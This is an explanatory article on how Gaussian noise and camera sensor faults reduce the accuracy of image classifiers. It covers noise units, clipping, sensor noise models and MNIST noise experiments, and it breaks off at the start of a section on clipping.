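# Gaussian noise, sensor faults and the accuracy of image classifiers

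## Gaussian noise as a change in the input distribution

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "7" or "frog". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable weights. A training algorithm changes the weights until the network's labels agree with those people gave to a large set of example pictures, the training set. The developer then measures accuracy, the share of correct labels, on a separate test set not used in training. A classifier with high accuracy on clean test pictures usually loses some accuracy when random noise disturbs the pixels, and more as the noise gets stronger. Cameras produce such noise in poor light and when their electronics degrade, so this loss matters wherever a machine acts on camera images.

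*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) expresses the usual notion of accuracy as a probability. A classifier f maps images to labels and is trained on samples from a probability distribution D. Its accuracy is the probability that f(x) equals the correct label y for a pair (x, y) drawn from D. Accuracy therefore depends on both the classifier and the distribution, and noise changes only the distribution.

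### Three data sets

Researchers measure the effect mostly on three public collections of labelled pictures. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has the smallest images. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, labelled 0 to 9. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels in shades of grey, stored as 784 numbers from 0 for background to 255 for ink. The original scans were pure black and white, and greys appear only because resizing smoothed the edges of the strokes. No one's handwriting appears in both the training and test sets. The first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, which matters when an experimenter uses only part of the test set.

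CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, spread evenly over ten classes that include airplane, cat, frog and truck. Every pixel has a red, green and blue value, so each image contains 3,072 numbers.

ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition based on it, which began in 2010. Its most widely used subset has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images, according to the ImageNet website. The labels of the test images are not public, so researchers commonly test on the validation images instead, as in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026). The data catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists no fixed height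 or width for the photographs, and experimenters resize them before use. The experiments in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) used 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers per image. Many of the photographs show several kinds of object, and even a person would struggle to match all of the data set's labels.

### The noise formula and its units

Take a clean image as a list x of n pixel values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Additive Gaussian noise turns it into

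x′ = x + ε, where each of the n entries of ε is an independent draw from N(0, σ²).

N(0, σ²) is the normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean zero and variance σ². Its standard deviation σ is the noise level: about 68% of draws lie within σ of zero and about 95% within 2σ. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) stresses that the network stays fixed and noise enters only during testing, whereas older work injected noise during training to improve the network. A fixed classifier's accuracy curve plots its test accuracy against σ.

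The variance is the square of the standard deviation σ, so when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, it is smaller than σ, and confusing the two changes the noise level substantially. "Noise of 0.05" could mean σ = 0.05, which is about 13 grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale of stored pixels, or a variance of 0.05, which is σ ≈ 0.22, or about 57 grey levels. The scale also changes both figures. Noise with σ = 0.1 and a variance of 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale has a standard deviation of 25.5 grey levels and a variance of about 650 on the 0 to 255 scale.

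*Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) labels its noise parameter "standard deviation: variance", which leaves unclear which of the two it means. At a value of 0.05, it reports an accuracy of about 18% on MNIST and 63% on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports 96.9% on MNIST at σ = 0.3. The noise in the 2020 paper is weaker than this whether 0.05 is a standard deviation or a variance (σ ≈ 0.22), so the ambiguity alone cannot explain the gap in MNIST accuracy. The classifiers, or the scaling of their inputs, must differ as well.

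Other papers use σ for a different quantity. Levene and Harris multiply σ by each input's standard deviation across the data. At σ = 0.5, a pixel with a standard deviation of 0.3 across digits receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, and a pixel that is blank in every digit receives none. In some of their runs, each pixel has only a 25, 50 or 75% chance of receiving noise. Comparing their curves with those of Ford and colleagues requires converting the axis. *Single Pixel Image Classification using an Ultrafast Digital Light Projector* (2026) starts from a noise intensity D with σ = √(2D), so σ = 0.1 corresponds to D = 0.005 and σ = 1 to D = 0.5.

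### Clipping

Noise pushes some pixels below 0 or above 1, and an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store such values. Clipping sets each of them to the nearest limit. A mid-grey pixel at 0.5 almost never needs clipping when σ = 0.1, because the limits are five standard deviations away. Clipping is much more common on MNIST, because the background is exactly 0. Half of the noise draws there are negative, and clipping sets those pixels back to 0.

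After clipping, the noise no longer averages to zero. It brightens a background pixel by σ/√(2π) on average, or about 0.4σ, which is roughly 30 grey levels at σ = 0.3. The mean squared noise on that pixel falls to σ²/2. Clipped noise is therefore weaker than unclipped noise with the same σ, and it depends on the original image. If two MNIST experiments use the same σ but only one clips, they test their classifiers on visibly different images.

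### The noisy distribution, and when it counts as covariate shift

Clean images follow some probability density p over the space of all possible images. It is high for arrangements of pixels that look like digits (or animals, or trucks) and practically zero almost everywhere else. Ford and colleagues write p for this natural distribution and q for the corrupted one. With unclipped Gaussian noise the relation between the two is exact. A noisy image z can come from any clean image x, provided that the noise happens to equal z − x, so q adds up all these possibilities:

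q(z) = ∫ p(x) g(z − x) dx,

where g is the density of the noise. This integral is the convolution of p with a Gaussian. It smooths the density over the space of images, even though each single picture becomes rougher. Probability that p concentrated on clean-looking digits spreads out into the surrounding space, and it spreads further as σ rises.

A difference of this kind between training and use is a distribution shift. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the rule that links an input to its correct label does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. The cartoons look quite different from the photographs, but the correct labels are still "cat" and "dog".

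*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) classifies Gaussian noise from defective sensors as covariate shift, because the content of the scene stays the same. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centreline. A degraded sensor, simulated with Gaussian noise, makes the images grainier but doesn't change the distribution of the plane's deviations from the centreline.

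Noise is covariate shift only if it leaves the correct label unchanged. Ford and colleagues explicitly assume that a noisy image has the same correct label as its clean original. Standard measurements of robustness rely on the same assumption, because they compare the classifier's answer on the noisy image with the clean image's label. The assumption is clearly reasonable for a digit at σ = 0.05, but with enough noise, a 3 and an 8 can produce the same noisy image.

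The convolution shows when noise changes the rule relating images to labels. The probability of a label, given a noisy image z, is an average over all the clean images that could have produced z, each weighted by p(x)g(z − x). As long as every clean image with appreciable weight has the same label, that label is certain and the rule holds. Once the weight spreads over several classes, the rule has changed. *TAFFY* (2026), on models for tabular data, uses the term "conditional shift" for a change in the inputs within each class that alters the probability of a label given the input but leaves the class proportions the same. Heavy noise has this effect because it blurs the density of every class and leaves as many 3s and 8s as before. The stable outputs in the runway example therefore cannot show which kind of shift has occurred, because they would be just as stable under either.

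*Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011) gives a more general argument for expecting covariate shift. If the input causes the label, a change in the inputs is no reason to think that the mechanism leading from input to label has changed too. In handwriting, the label causes the image, because the writer decides to write a 7 and then writes it. So this argument doesn't apply to noisy digits, and the case for covariate shift must depend on σ being small compared with the differences between classes.

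### How far noise moves an image

An image with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space, and adding noise moves that point. The squared distance it moves is the sum of the squares of n independent draws. Each square averages σ², so the sum averages nσ² and the typical distance is σ√n. With so many terms, the distance hardly varies, and its standard deviation is about σ/√2 whatever the value of n. For a 28 by 28 digit, √n is 28, so at σ = 0.3 the noisy version lies about 8.4 from the original, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Almost all noisy copies of a digit therefore lie in a thin shell around it.

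Ford and colleagues show that Gaussian noise of a given σ moves a point farther when there are more dimensions. At σ = 0.1, a typical noisy point is 0.17 from its starting point in three dimensions and 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. The table gives the corresponding distances for other noise levels, calculated without clipping.

| σ | Variance | Grey levels (of 255) | Length, MNIST | Length, CIFAR-10 | Length, ImageNet at 256 × 256 |
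|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 12.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 22.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 25.5 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 44.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 76.5 | 8.4 | 16.6 | 133.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 127.5 | 14.0 | 27.7 | 221.7 |

For comparison, an all-black and an all-white image of MNIST size are 28 apart, the maximum for images of that size. Clipping shortens the displacement, from 8.4 to about 5.9 if every pixel started at exactly 0 or 1, as most MNIST pixels nearly do.

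Training adjusts the network's output at the training images and, since the function is continuous, close to them. The MNIST training digits have flat, empty backgrounds, whereas a digit with noise at σ = 0.3 has speckle everywhere and lies in a region where no training image constrained the output. The network has to extrapolate there, which can work well: Ford and colleagues measured 96.9% accuracy in this region. The noise moves the image a distance of 8.4 in a random direction, so the displacement along any given line is typically only about 0.3. Whether the label changes depends on how close the image is to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes.

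### Lost information and mismatch

No classifier can recover all of the accuracy lost to noise. In a simple example, each picture is a single pixel whose value before noise is 0.4 for class A and 0.6 for class B, and both classes are equally common. The best rule sets the threshold at 0.5. At σ = 0.02, the threshold is five standard deviations from either value, and the rule misclassifies fewer than one picture in a million. At σ = 0.1, it is one standard deviation away, and the rule misclassifies 16% of them. More training data or a filter would not help, because a reading of 0.55 can come from either class and the picture contains no other information.

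If all 784 pixels of a larger picture differ between the classes by that same amount, averaging them divides the standard deviation of the noise by 28, and at σ = 0.1 there are practically no errors. This is why a digit can stay legible at a noise level that makes each single pixel unreliable.

A classifier can do badly on noisy pictures even when perfect accuracy is possible. Suppose that it learned from clean pictures to look only at the top-left pixel. It would score 100% on clean pictures but 84% at σ = 0.1. This rule would fit the clean training set as well as averaging the pixels would. The 16-point loss comes from the mismatch between training and test inputs. Including noisy pictures in the training set would have favored a rule that also used the other pixels.

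Let A*(σ) be the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach at noise level σ. The drop from A*(0) to A*(σ) is the accuracy lost because the noise destroyed information. Better preparation could in principle close the gap between A*(σ) and an actual classifier's accuracy, though part of that gap usually exists on clean images too. A*(σ) cannot rise as σ grows, because anyone with the less noisy image could add more noise to it and apply the best classifier for the higher level. Putting a filter in front of the network doesn't change A*(σ), because the filter and network together are also a classifier.

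Nobody can compute A*(σ) for real photographs, because that would require knowing p, but the accuracy that any person or network achieves on noisy images is a lower bound on it. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an experiment by Dodge and Karam in which people recognised noisy images better than convolutional networks did, even after the networks were fine-tuned on noise, so the images still contained information that the networks failed to use. Networks trained on noise also provide lower bounds, such as the 77.5% that Ford and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.15 in both training and testing. The best possible accuracy at that noise level may be much higher, since the same network labelled 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly and made most of its mistakes on images outside the training set.

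## How cameras produce noise and faults

The formula x′ = x + ε adds independent noise with the same standard deviation σ to every pixel. In a camera, the error in a pixel depends on how much light reached it and on the electronics and software that processed the reading. Some faults replace the pixel's value instead of adding an error to it.

### From the lens to the stored picture

*RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2023) divides a camera into a lens, a body, a Bayer filter, an image sensor and an image signal processor. The lens can blur, dim or distort the image, but it adds no random noise. The Bayer filter sits behind the lens and is a mosaic of colour filters in cells of two green, one red and one blue. Each pixel records only one colour, and its filter blocks much of the remaining light, so the pixel has fewer photons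 to count.

In each pixel, a photodiode turns a fraction of the arriving photons into electrons. Photons arrive at random, so the electron count varies between exposures even when the scene doesn't change, which is called shot noise. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that collects 100 electrons on average therefore has a standard deviation of 10, or 10% of its signal, while one that collects 10,000 has a standard deviation of 100, or 1%. Heat also frees electrons, even in darkness. This dark current adds an offset that grows with exposure time, plus some shot noise of its own.

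The readout circuits convert the charge to a voltage and amplify it, adding read noise that does not depend on the amount of light. Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018), in *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise*, also describe cross-talk, in which the charge in one pixel affects the readings of its neighbours, so their errors are correlated. A converter then rounds the voltage to a whole number. The variance of this quantisation error is one-twelfth of the square of the step size. In an 8-bit file, that is a standard deviation of 0.29 grey levels, or about 0.001 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is usually negligible.

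The image signal processor fills in the missing colours, reduces noise, sharpens edges, corrects lens distortion and compresses the result. It adds little noise but changes the noise already there.

### The Poisson-Gaussian model

Azzari and colleagues combine these sources into two terms. If y is the true brightness of a pixel on the 0 to 1 scale, the variance of its noise before clipping is

σ²(y) = a·y + b.

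In the noise variance a·y + b, the term a·y is shot noise, which grows with brightness. The constant b covers read noise and everything else present in the dark. Suppose F electrons correspond to a pixel value of 1 and the read noise is r electrons. A pixel of brightness y then collects yF electrons on average, with a variance of yF + r². Dividing the variance by F² to return to the 0 to 1 scale gives a = 1/F and b = (r/F)².

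A Poisson distribution is close to a Gaussian once its mean reaches about 5, so in practice the model uses Gaussian noise at each pixel, with a σ that depends on brightness. The usual argument for Gaussian noise is the central limit theorem, which says that a sum of many small independent errors has a bell-shaped distribution. As Azzari and colleagues point out, the theorem gives no reason to expect the same variance at every pixel, or independence between pixels.

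One test of the model used 30 raw pictures of a still scene, taken with a Samsung phone sensor at ISO 1250, a fairly high amplification. Averaging the pictures removes almost all the noise, and the spread of values at each pixel measures the noise there. Fitting the formula variance = a × brightness + b gave a = 0.004315 and b = 0.00005814, so σ is about 0.008 in black areas, 0.047 at mid-grey and 0.066 at full white. At a brightness of 0.3, the measured variance was 0.0014, close to the predicted 0.00135. At 0.95, it was 0.0024, well below the predicted 0.0042, because clipping at white cut off the upper part of the spread. If all the brightness-dependent variance is shot noise, full scale on this sensor was about 230 electrons and the read noise a little under 2 electrons.

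### Measuring both parts

The standard way to measure a and b is the photon-transfer method, described in *Standard 1288, Release 4.0 Linear* (European Machine Vision Association [EMVA], 2021). The tester lights the bare sensor evenly and takes two pictures at each of at least 50 exposure levels, from darkness to the maximum grey value. The mean of each pair gives the signal. To find the noise, the tester subtracts one picture from the other, which removes differences between pixels that stay the same from frame to frame. Because the noise in the two pictures is independent, subtraction doubles its variance, so the tester halves the variance of the difference. On a one-megapixel sensor, the statistical uncertainty of this variance is about 0.14%.

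Plotted against the signal, the variances should form a straight line:

variance = (K²σ_d² + 1/12) + K × (signal above the dark level).

Here σ_d is the dark noise in electrons, 1/12 is the quantisation noise, and K is the gain, the number of grey levels per electron. A signal of n electrons has a shot-noise variance of n. Amplification turns the signal into Kn and the variance into K²n, so the slope, the variance divided by the signal, is K. The tester fits the line from zero to 70% of saturation to avoid clipping.

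EMVA illustrates its method with a simulated 12-bit camera that has a gain of 0.1 and a dark noise of 30 electrons. The camera's line starts at a noise variance of 9.08 and rises by 0.1 for each grey level of signal. To recover the dark noise, the tester subtracts 1/12 from 9.08, takes the square root to get 3 grey levels, and divides by the gain to get 30 electrons.

The method requires a sensor whose output is proportional to light and whose noise is independent between pixels and between frames. EMVA excludes pictures that software has demosaiced, denoised or sharpened. According to *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras*, a growing number of cameras do not fit the linear model, and EMVA issued a second document, Release 4.0 General, for them. The single pair of constants also describes only the average pixel, not the differences between pixels. *Physics-Guided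 Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) measures those differences separately, from frames shot with the lens covered, because neglecting them makes simulated low-light pictures less realistic.

### When one σ is a fair approximation

This example uses linear raw values, which are unprocessed and proportional to light, from a sensor with a read noise of 5 electrons. If full scale is 100 electrons, a mid-grey pixel collects 50 and has a noise of √(50 + 25) = 8.7 electrons, so σ is about 0.087 of full scale. The table repeats the calculation for other full scales, ignoring clipping. A small full scale corresponds to dim light and high amplification.

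| Electrons at full scale | σ in black | σ at mid-grey | σ in white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.087 | 0.112 |
| 15 | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.422 |

The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's collection of artificially damaged ImageNet photographs, has a σ of 0.38. This sensor would reach that level at mid-grey if its full scale were about 15 electrons, far below the phone's full scale of roughly 230 at ISO 1250. The comparison is rough because ImageNet-C adds noise to finished pictures, not raw values.

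With a full scale of 10,000 electrons, white areas are 20 times as noisy as black ones, so no single σ describes both. With a full scale of 15 electrons, the ratio is only about 1.3, because read noise is the main source of noise at every brightness. For raw values, one σ is therefore a fair approximation in very dim scenes, or in any scene where the brightness hardly varies.

Very dim scenes justify a constant σ, but they are also where the assumptions of a Gaussian shape and zero mean are least reliable. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) examined frames taken without light and found that read noise produces large errors more often than a Gaussian would. The Tukey lambda distribution, a more flexible family of curves, fitted much better, with an R² of 0.972 in one example. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021)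 found that noise in extreme low light also has a nonzero mean, which differs between colours and gives the picture a tint. Clipping at black is common in these scenes too.

### How processing changes the noise

Raw noise can be close to independent between pixels, as Azzari and colleagues found for the Samsung sensor, though a Foveon X3 sensor showed mild row or column striping. Demosaicing, which fills in the two colours each pixel did not record, ends this independence. In a simple version, the green value at a red pixel is the average of its four green neighbours. If the neighbours have independent noise with standard deviation σ, the average has noise with standard deviation σ/2 and a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. The finished green channel therefore alternates between noisier and smoother pixels, and neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign.

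Noise reduction averages each pixel with its neighbours, usually less near edges than in flat areas. The remaining noise is weaker, forms soft blotches instead of fine grain, and depends on what the picture shows. Sharpening then amplifies differences between neighbouring pixels, including those caused by noise.

Gamma correction raises each linear value to a power of about 1/2.2, which brightens the shadows. It also multiplies small errors by the slope of its curve, which is steep near black and shallow near white. In the 100-electron example, σ falls from 0.107 to about 0.052 at a linear value of 0.9 and rises from 0.059 to about 0.094 at 0.1. Finished pictures therefore look noisiest in the shadows, even though the raw noise is larger in bright areas. In a well-lit picture, where shot noise dominates, the curve almost exactly cancels the growth of σ with brightness. A single σ can then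 describe the gamma-corrected picture much better than the raw one, at least before noise reduction.

The curve also skews the noise. It maps a linear value of 0.1 to 0.35. An error of one σ upwards gives 0.43, but the same error downwards gives 0.23, so the noise distribution gets a longer tail on the dark side and its mean shifts.

Shrinking a photograph to the size a classifier accepts changes σ again. Averaging blocks of 16 by 16 pixels divides the σ of independent noise by 16. If all the pixels in a row share the same error, its σ falls only by a factor of 4, because each block contains only 16 independent values of that error, one per row. Stripes that were barely visible in the full-size picture can therefore remain after shrinking has removed most of the grain.

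### What counts as a fault

*Evaluating Functional Safety in Automotive Image Sensors*, by the sensor manufacturer onsemi (2018), defines a fault as any difference between a sensor's output and that of a fault-free device. This definition covers thousands of possible faults in single pixels, rows, columns, whole frames, the converter and the data link. For defective pixels, EMVA instead lets each user decide how much deviation is too much. It sets no threshold and asks manufacturers to publish histograms of how far pixels deviate.

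Ceccarelli and Secci went through a vehicle camera component by component, asked how each could fail, and added cases from the literature. Their list has 26 failures:

- **Lens only:** wrong brightness, blur, broken lens, broken vibration reduction, dirt, flare and rain.
- **Lens and body:** salt water, condensation, heat, ice, sand, water and wind.
- **Body only:** electrical overload.
- **Bayer filter:** a missing or failed filter, which leaves the colours wrong.
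- **Image sensor:** banding, bright lines burnt in by the lasers of other vehicles' lidar, dead pixels and dust spots.
- **Image signal processor:** no output at all, or missing demosaicing, noise reduction, sharpening, lens-distortion correction or colour-fringe correction.

The list of camera failures does not include how likely each one is, because no reference data was found.

The next table compares the main faults with the four assumptions behind Gaussian noise. "Fresh" means the camera makes a new random error in every frame.

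| Fault | Additive? | Zero-mean? | Independent between pixels? | Fresh in every frame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pixel (always black) | No, it replaces the value | No | Mostly, positions are scattered | No |
| Stuck pixel (any constant value) | No, it replaces the value | No | Mostly | No |
| Hot pixel | Yes, until it saturates | No, always too bright | Mostly | No, apart from its own shot noise |
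| Missing or repeated row or column | No | No | No | Usually not, but it can come and go |
| Banding | Yes | Roughly | No, a whole line shares one error | Yes for row noise, no for fixed stripes |
| Abnormal gain | No, it multiplies the signal | No | Only if each pixel has its own error | No |
| Abnormal read noise | Yes | Usually | Yes, unless pixels share the faulty circuit | Yes |
| Lens fault | No, apart from flare or haze | No | No | No, it persists or changes slowly |
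| Missing noise reduction | Yes, it leaves sensor noise in place | Roughly | No, after demosaicing | Yes |
| Other processor faults | No | No | No | No, the same input gives the same error |

Only abnormal read noise can satisfy all four conditions. It can also produce very high noise levels in ordinary light. With a full scale of 100 electrons, read noise would have to rise from 5 to about 37 electrons for σ at mid-grey to reach 0.38. Missing noise reduction comes fairly close to satisfying the conditions, but the noise it leaves depends on brightness. *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers* (Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2023) simulates missing noise reduction with speckle noise, which scales with the pixel value, instead of Gaussian noise of constant σ.

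Banding can have a Gaussian distribution, but it appears as stripes, unlike typical Gaussian noise. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) models it as one zero-mean Gaussian draw per row, which every pixel in that row shares. A histogram of the errors would show a bell curve but not the stripes. Stripes that stay in place from frame to frame are a fixed pattern, and EMVA measures how much of the variation between pixels comes from rows, columns and individual pixels.

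Hot pixels are by far the most common defect that develops in use, according to *Temporal Image Forensics*, a review of how sensors age by Jöchl and Uhl (2025). A hot pixel has an unusually high dark current, so it gets brighter with longer exposures. Many also have a constant offset, and amplification increases both. In one study, 2–3% of the defective pixels were fully saturated at ISO 1600, which made them look stuck. Five studies in the review found no pixels that had truly lost their sensitivity to light. Defects that develop with age mostly make pixels too bright, which is a reason for caution about simulations that use black pixels, such as those of Atif and colleagues.

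### How pixel defects accumulate

The defects appear suddenly, between one picture and the next, and are normally permanent. Their number grows at a steady rate, which one study in Jöchl and Uhl's review measured at 0.035 new defects a month per megapixel. At that rate, a 20-megapixel camera would gain about 8 a year and have 84 after ten years, or about 4 per million pixels. Sarkar, Ye and colleagues (2023) test *FixPix*, a method for repairing defective pixels, at corruption rates from 0.01% to 85%. On a 20-megapixel sensor, 0.01% is 2,000 pixels, which would take well over 200 years of ageing at the measured rate. Normal ageing affects very few pixels, though strong radiation, for example in satellites, can cause much faster damage.

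A formula in the review relates the number of defects per square millimetre per year to the sensor's pixel size and ISO setting. For the type of CMOS sensor now standard in phones and cameras, halving the pixel width multiplies defects per square millimetre by about 8 and defects per pixel by about 2. Quadrupling the ISO setting roughly doubles the number detected, because amplification makes faint defects noticeable. Jöchl and Uhl tested the formula on eight cameras over about 17 months and found only a partial match. One camera had its highest defect rate at its lowest ISO setting. Two others appeared to gain no defects at ISO 3200, probably because their software hid them.

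Cosmic rays are the leading suspected cause of sensor defects. In one experiment, researchers kept sensors near sea level, in a laboratory 3,450 metres up on the Jungfraujoch in Switzerland, underground, and on aeroplanes. Neutrons from cosmic rays are about 10 times as dense at the mountain laboratory as at sea level and about 100 times as dense in flight, and the number of defects rose accordingly. Storing sensors underground reduced large defects by a factor of 10 to 1,000 but had almost no effect on small ones, so cosmic rays are probably not the only cause. Heat can repair the damage. After 24 hours at 110°C, nearly all the defects had disappeared.

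Manufacturers record defective pixels in a map at the factory, and the camera fills them in from their neighbours. As Sarkar and colleagues note, the map misses any defect that develops later. Demosaicing spreads the error from an unmapped defect to the surrounding pixels. If two such defects lie within the same block of 5 by 5 pixels, demosaicing and JPEG compression together can spread the errors over a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Such pairs are rare on a large sensor. In a 20-megapixel camera, the chance of one reaches 4% only after 128 defects have developed, which would take about 15 years at the measured rate.

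## How accuracy on handwritten digits falls as noise grows

Levene and Harris tested one trained network on MNIST at noise levels from σ = 0 to σ = 1, in unusually fine increments of 0.01. The simple network takes the 784 pixels as a flat list and passes them through three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. It labels 97.9% of clean digits correctly. The test set was a balanced subset of 1,000 images, and performance on all 10,000 clean test images did not differ significantly.

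### The Brier score

Levene and Harris did not plot accuracy. They used the multi-class Brier score, which also depends on how sure the network is of its answer. For each image, the network gives every digit k a probability p_k, and the ten probabilities add up to 1. Let y_k be 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. The score of one image is

½ Σ (y_k − p_k)², summed over the ten digits,

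and the Brier score is the average over all test images. Lower is better. An image scores 0 if the network puts all its probability on the correct digit, and 1 if it puts it all on a single wrong one. A network that ignored the picture and gave every digit 10% would score 0.45. On clean digits, the network scored 0.0137.

The score varies slightly between random draws of noise with the same σ, so Levene and Harris used simulation to estimate an upper bound that the score stays within 95% of the time. They divided this bound by the clean score, 0.0137, so a value of 2 means the bound is twice the clean score.

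### The fitted curve

To these values they fitted a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used for growth that levels off:

f(σ) = d + (a − d) exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

Here a is the curve's upper limit, b sets how steep it is, c is the noise level at which it is steepest, and d is its lower limit. With noise on every pixel, the fit gave a = 31.33, b = 4.54, c = 0.399 and d = 0.56.

The bound grows slowly up to a "knee" at σ = 0.187, where the curve bends most sharply. It then climbs steeply, fastest at σ = 0.399, before levelling off towards its upper limit. The early growth is slow only by comparison, since the bound has already doubled by σ = 0.153 and is 2.8 times the clean score at the knee. Levene and Harris suggest that the network is nearly linear for small changes to its input, that errors compound as the changes grow, and that noise eventually dominates the prediction. Their method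 treats the network as a black box, so it doesn't test this explanation.

The next table evaluates the fitted formula and multiplies the result by 0.0137 to return to the Brier score.

| σ (multiple of each pixel's standard deviation) | Bound ÷ clean score | Bound on the Brier score | Lowest accuracy consistent with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.016 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.043 | 83% |
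| 0.5 | 16.9 | 0.23 | 7% |
| 1 | 29.4 | 0.40 | 0% |

The bounds are on the Brier score, but they also limit the accuracy. The network misreads a digit only when it gives some wrong digit at least as much probability as the right one, so a misread image scores at least 0.25, the score when the two digits each get half the probability. The error rate is therefore at most four times the Brier score. This limit is informative at σ = 0.2 but nearly useless at σ = 0.5, where a bound of 0.23 is consistent with any accuracy from 7% to 100%, since a correct answer given with low confidence can score as much as 0.45.

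If the network were always certain of its answer, right or wrong, the Brier score would equal the error rate. A score of 0.40 at σ = 1 would then mean 60% accuracy, six times the accuracy of random guessing. The Brier score alone can't establish Levene and Harris's claim that the network loses any meaningful predictive power in the last stretch of the curve.

The fit is also poor where the noise is weakest. The ratio should start at 1, but the formula gives 0.63 at σ = 0 and stays below 1 until about σ = 0.08, which would wrongly imply that a little noise improves the network. R² is still 0.9991 because the large values further up the curve dominate it. For faint noise, the simulated values are more reliable than the formula.

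When each pixel had a 25% chance of receiving noise, the bound doubled at σ = 0.465, compared with 0.153 when every pixel received noise. Having fewer noisy pixels explains only part of this difference, because the mean squared noise across the image at the doubling point was still 2.3 times as large as with noise on every pixel. For this network, weak noise on every pixel did more harm than the same total squared noise on about a quarter of them.

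### Other measurements on MNIST

Levene and Harris multiply σ by each pixel's standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5 for values between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation of their noise is at most half of σ. The knee at σ = 0.187 is therefore at most 0.094 on the pixel scale, or 24 grey levels.

*Strategies for Robust Image Classification* tested a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, that was 97.4% accurate on clean images. *Networks with pixel embedding* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2020) tested another convolutional network, 98.7% accurate on clean images, using noise with a mean above zero. *Single Pixel Image Classification using an Ultrafast Digital Light Projector* simulated Gaussian noise on digits reduced to pure black and white. The table lists these results with those of Levene and Harris and the result at σ = 0.3 from Ford and colleagues.

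| Study | Training images | Noise on the 0 to 1 scale | Accuracy on noisy digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levene and Harris | Clean | At most 0.1 (their σ = 0.2) | About 83% or more |
| *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* | Clean | σ = 0.22 if "0.05" is a variance | About 18% |
| Liu and colleagues | Clean | σ = 0.02, mean 0.1 | 53% |
| Ford and colleagues | Clean | σ = 0.3 | 96.9% |
| *Single Pixel Image Classification* | Apparently noisy | σ = 0.5 | Above 95% |

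The single-pixel study adds noise at the network's input layer and plots validation accuracy over 300 passes through the training data, so the network apparently learned with the noise present. Its results show how well a network can learn from noisy digits, so they don't belong on the same curve as results from networks trained on clean ones. At σ = 1, where people can barely make out the digits, accuracy dropped markedly and fluctuated from one pass to the next.

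Black-and-white digits also tolerate a lot of noise. Every pixel starts at 0 or 1, so the noise must move it more than 0.5 toward the other value to push it past the halfway point. At σ = 0.22, this happens to 1.3% of pixels, or about 10 in a digit. At σ = 0.5, it happens to 16%, or about 124. Ordinary MNIST pixels cluster near 0 and 1, so these figures are roughly right for them too.

A simple threshold would therefore restore almost the whole digit at the noise level where the 2020 network scored 18%, so lost information can't explain that score. Training on noisy digits brought accuracy back to within about a percentage point of its level on clean digits.

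### MNIST-C

Results on *MNIST-C*, the standard collection of damaged digits, support the view that moderate noise need not be harmful. Mu and Gilmer (2019) built the collection by choosing 15 kinds of damage from a list of 31 and setting each to a strength that lowers accuracy but leaves the digit readable. The 15 include shot noise and impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, but not Gaussian noise. An ordinary convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy on clean digits scored 98.3% with shot noise and 95.2% with impulse noise. Shifting the digit within the frame lowered accuracy far more, to 56.3%.

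The name MNIST-C also refers to a different collection. In *RECAP*, Zhang (2026) applied the 15 kinds of damage from ImageNet-C, which include Gaussian noise, to MNIST at five strengths each. Zhang reports how much each network's error rises above its clean level, as a percentage of the rise for AlexNet, an older network. The average over all 15 kinds was 52.1% for a plain feedforward network and 99.9% for ResNet-18, a much deeper convolutional one. Zhang's own method had the lowest average, 34.1%, but it misclassified 11.7% of clean digits. These averages combine noise with blur, fog and other damage, so they don't show which network handles Gaussian noise best, and they aren't interchangeable with results on the other MNIST-C collection.

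### How clipping brightens the background

*Strategies for Robust Image Classification* clips noisy pixels, so its noise brightens the black background on average. The size of the shift is the mean of the noise draws with every negative one replaced by 0:

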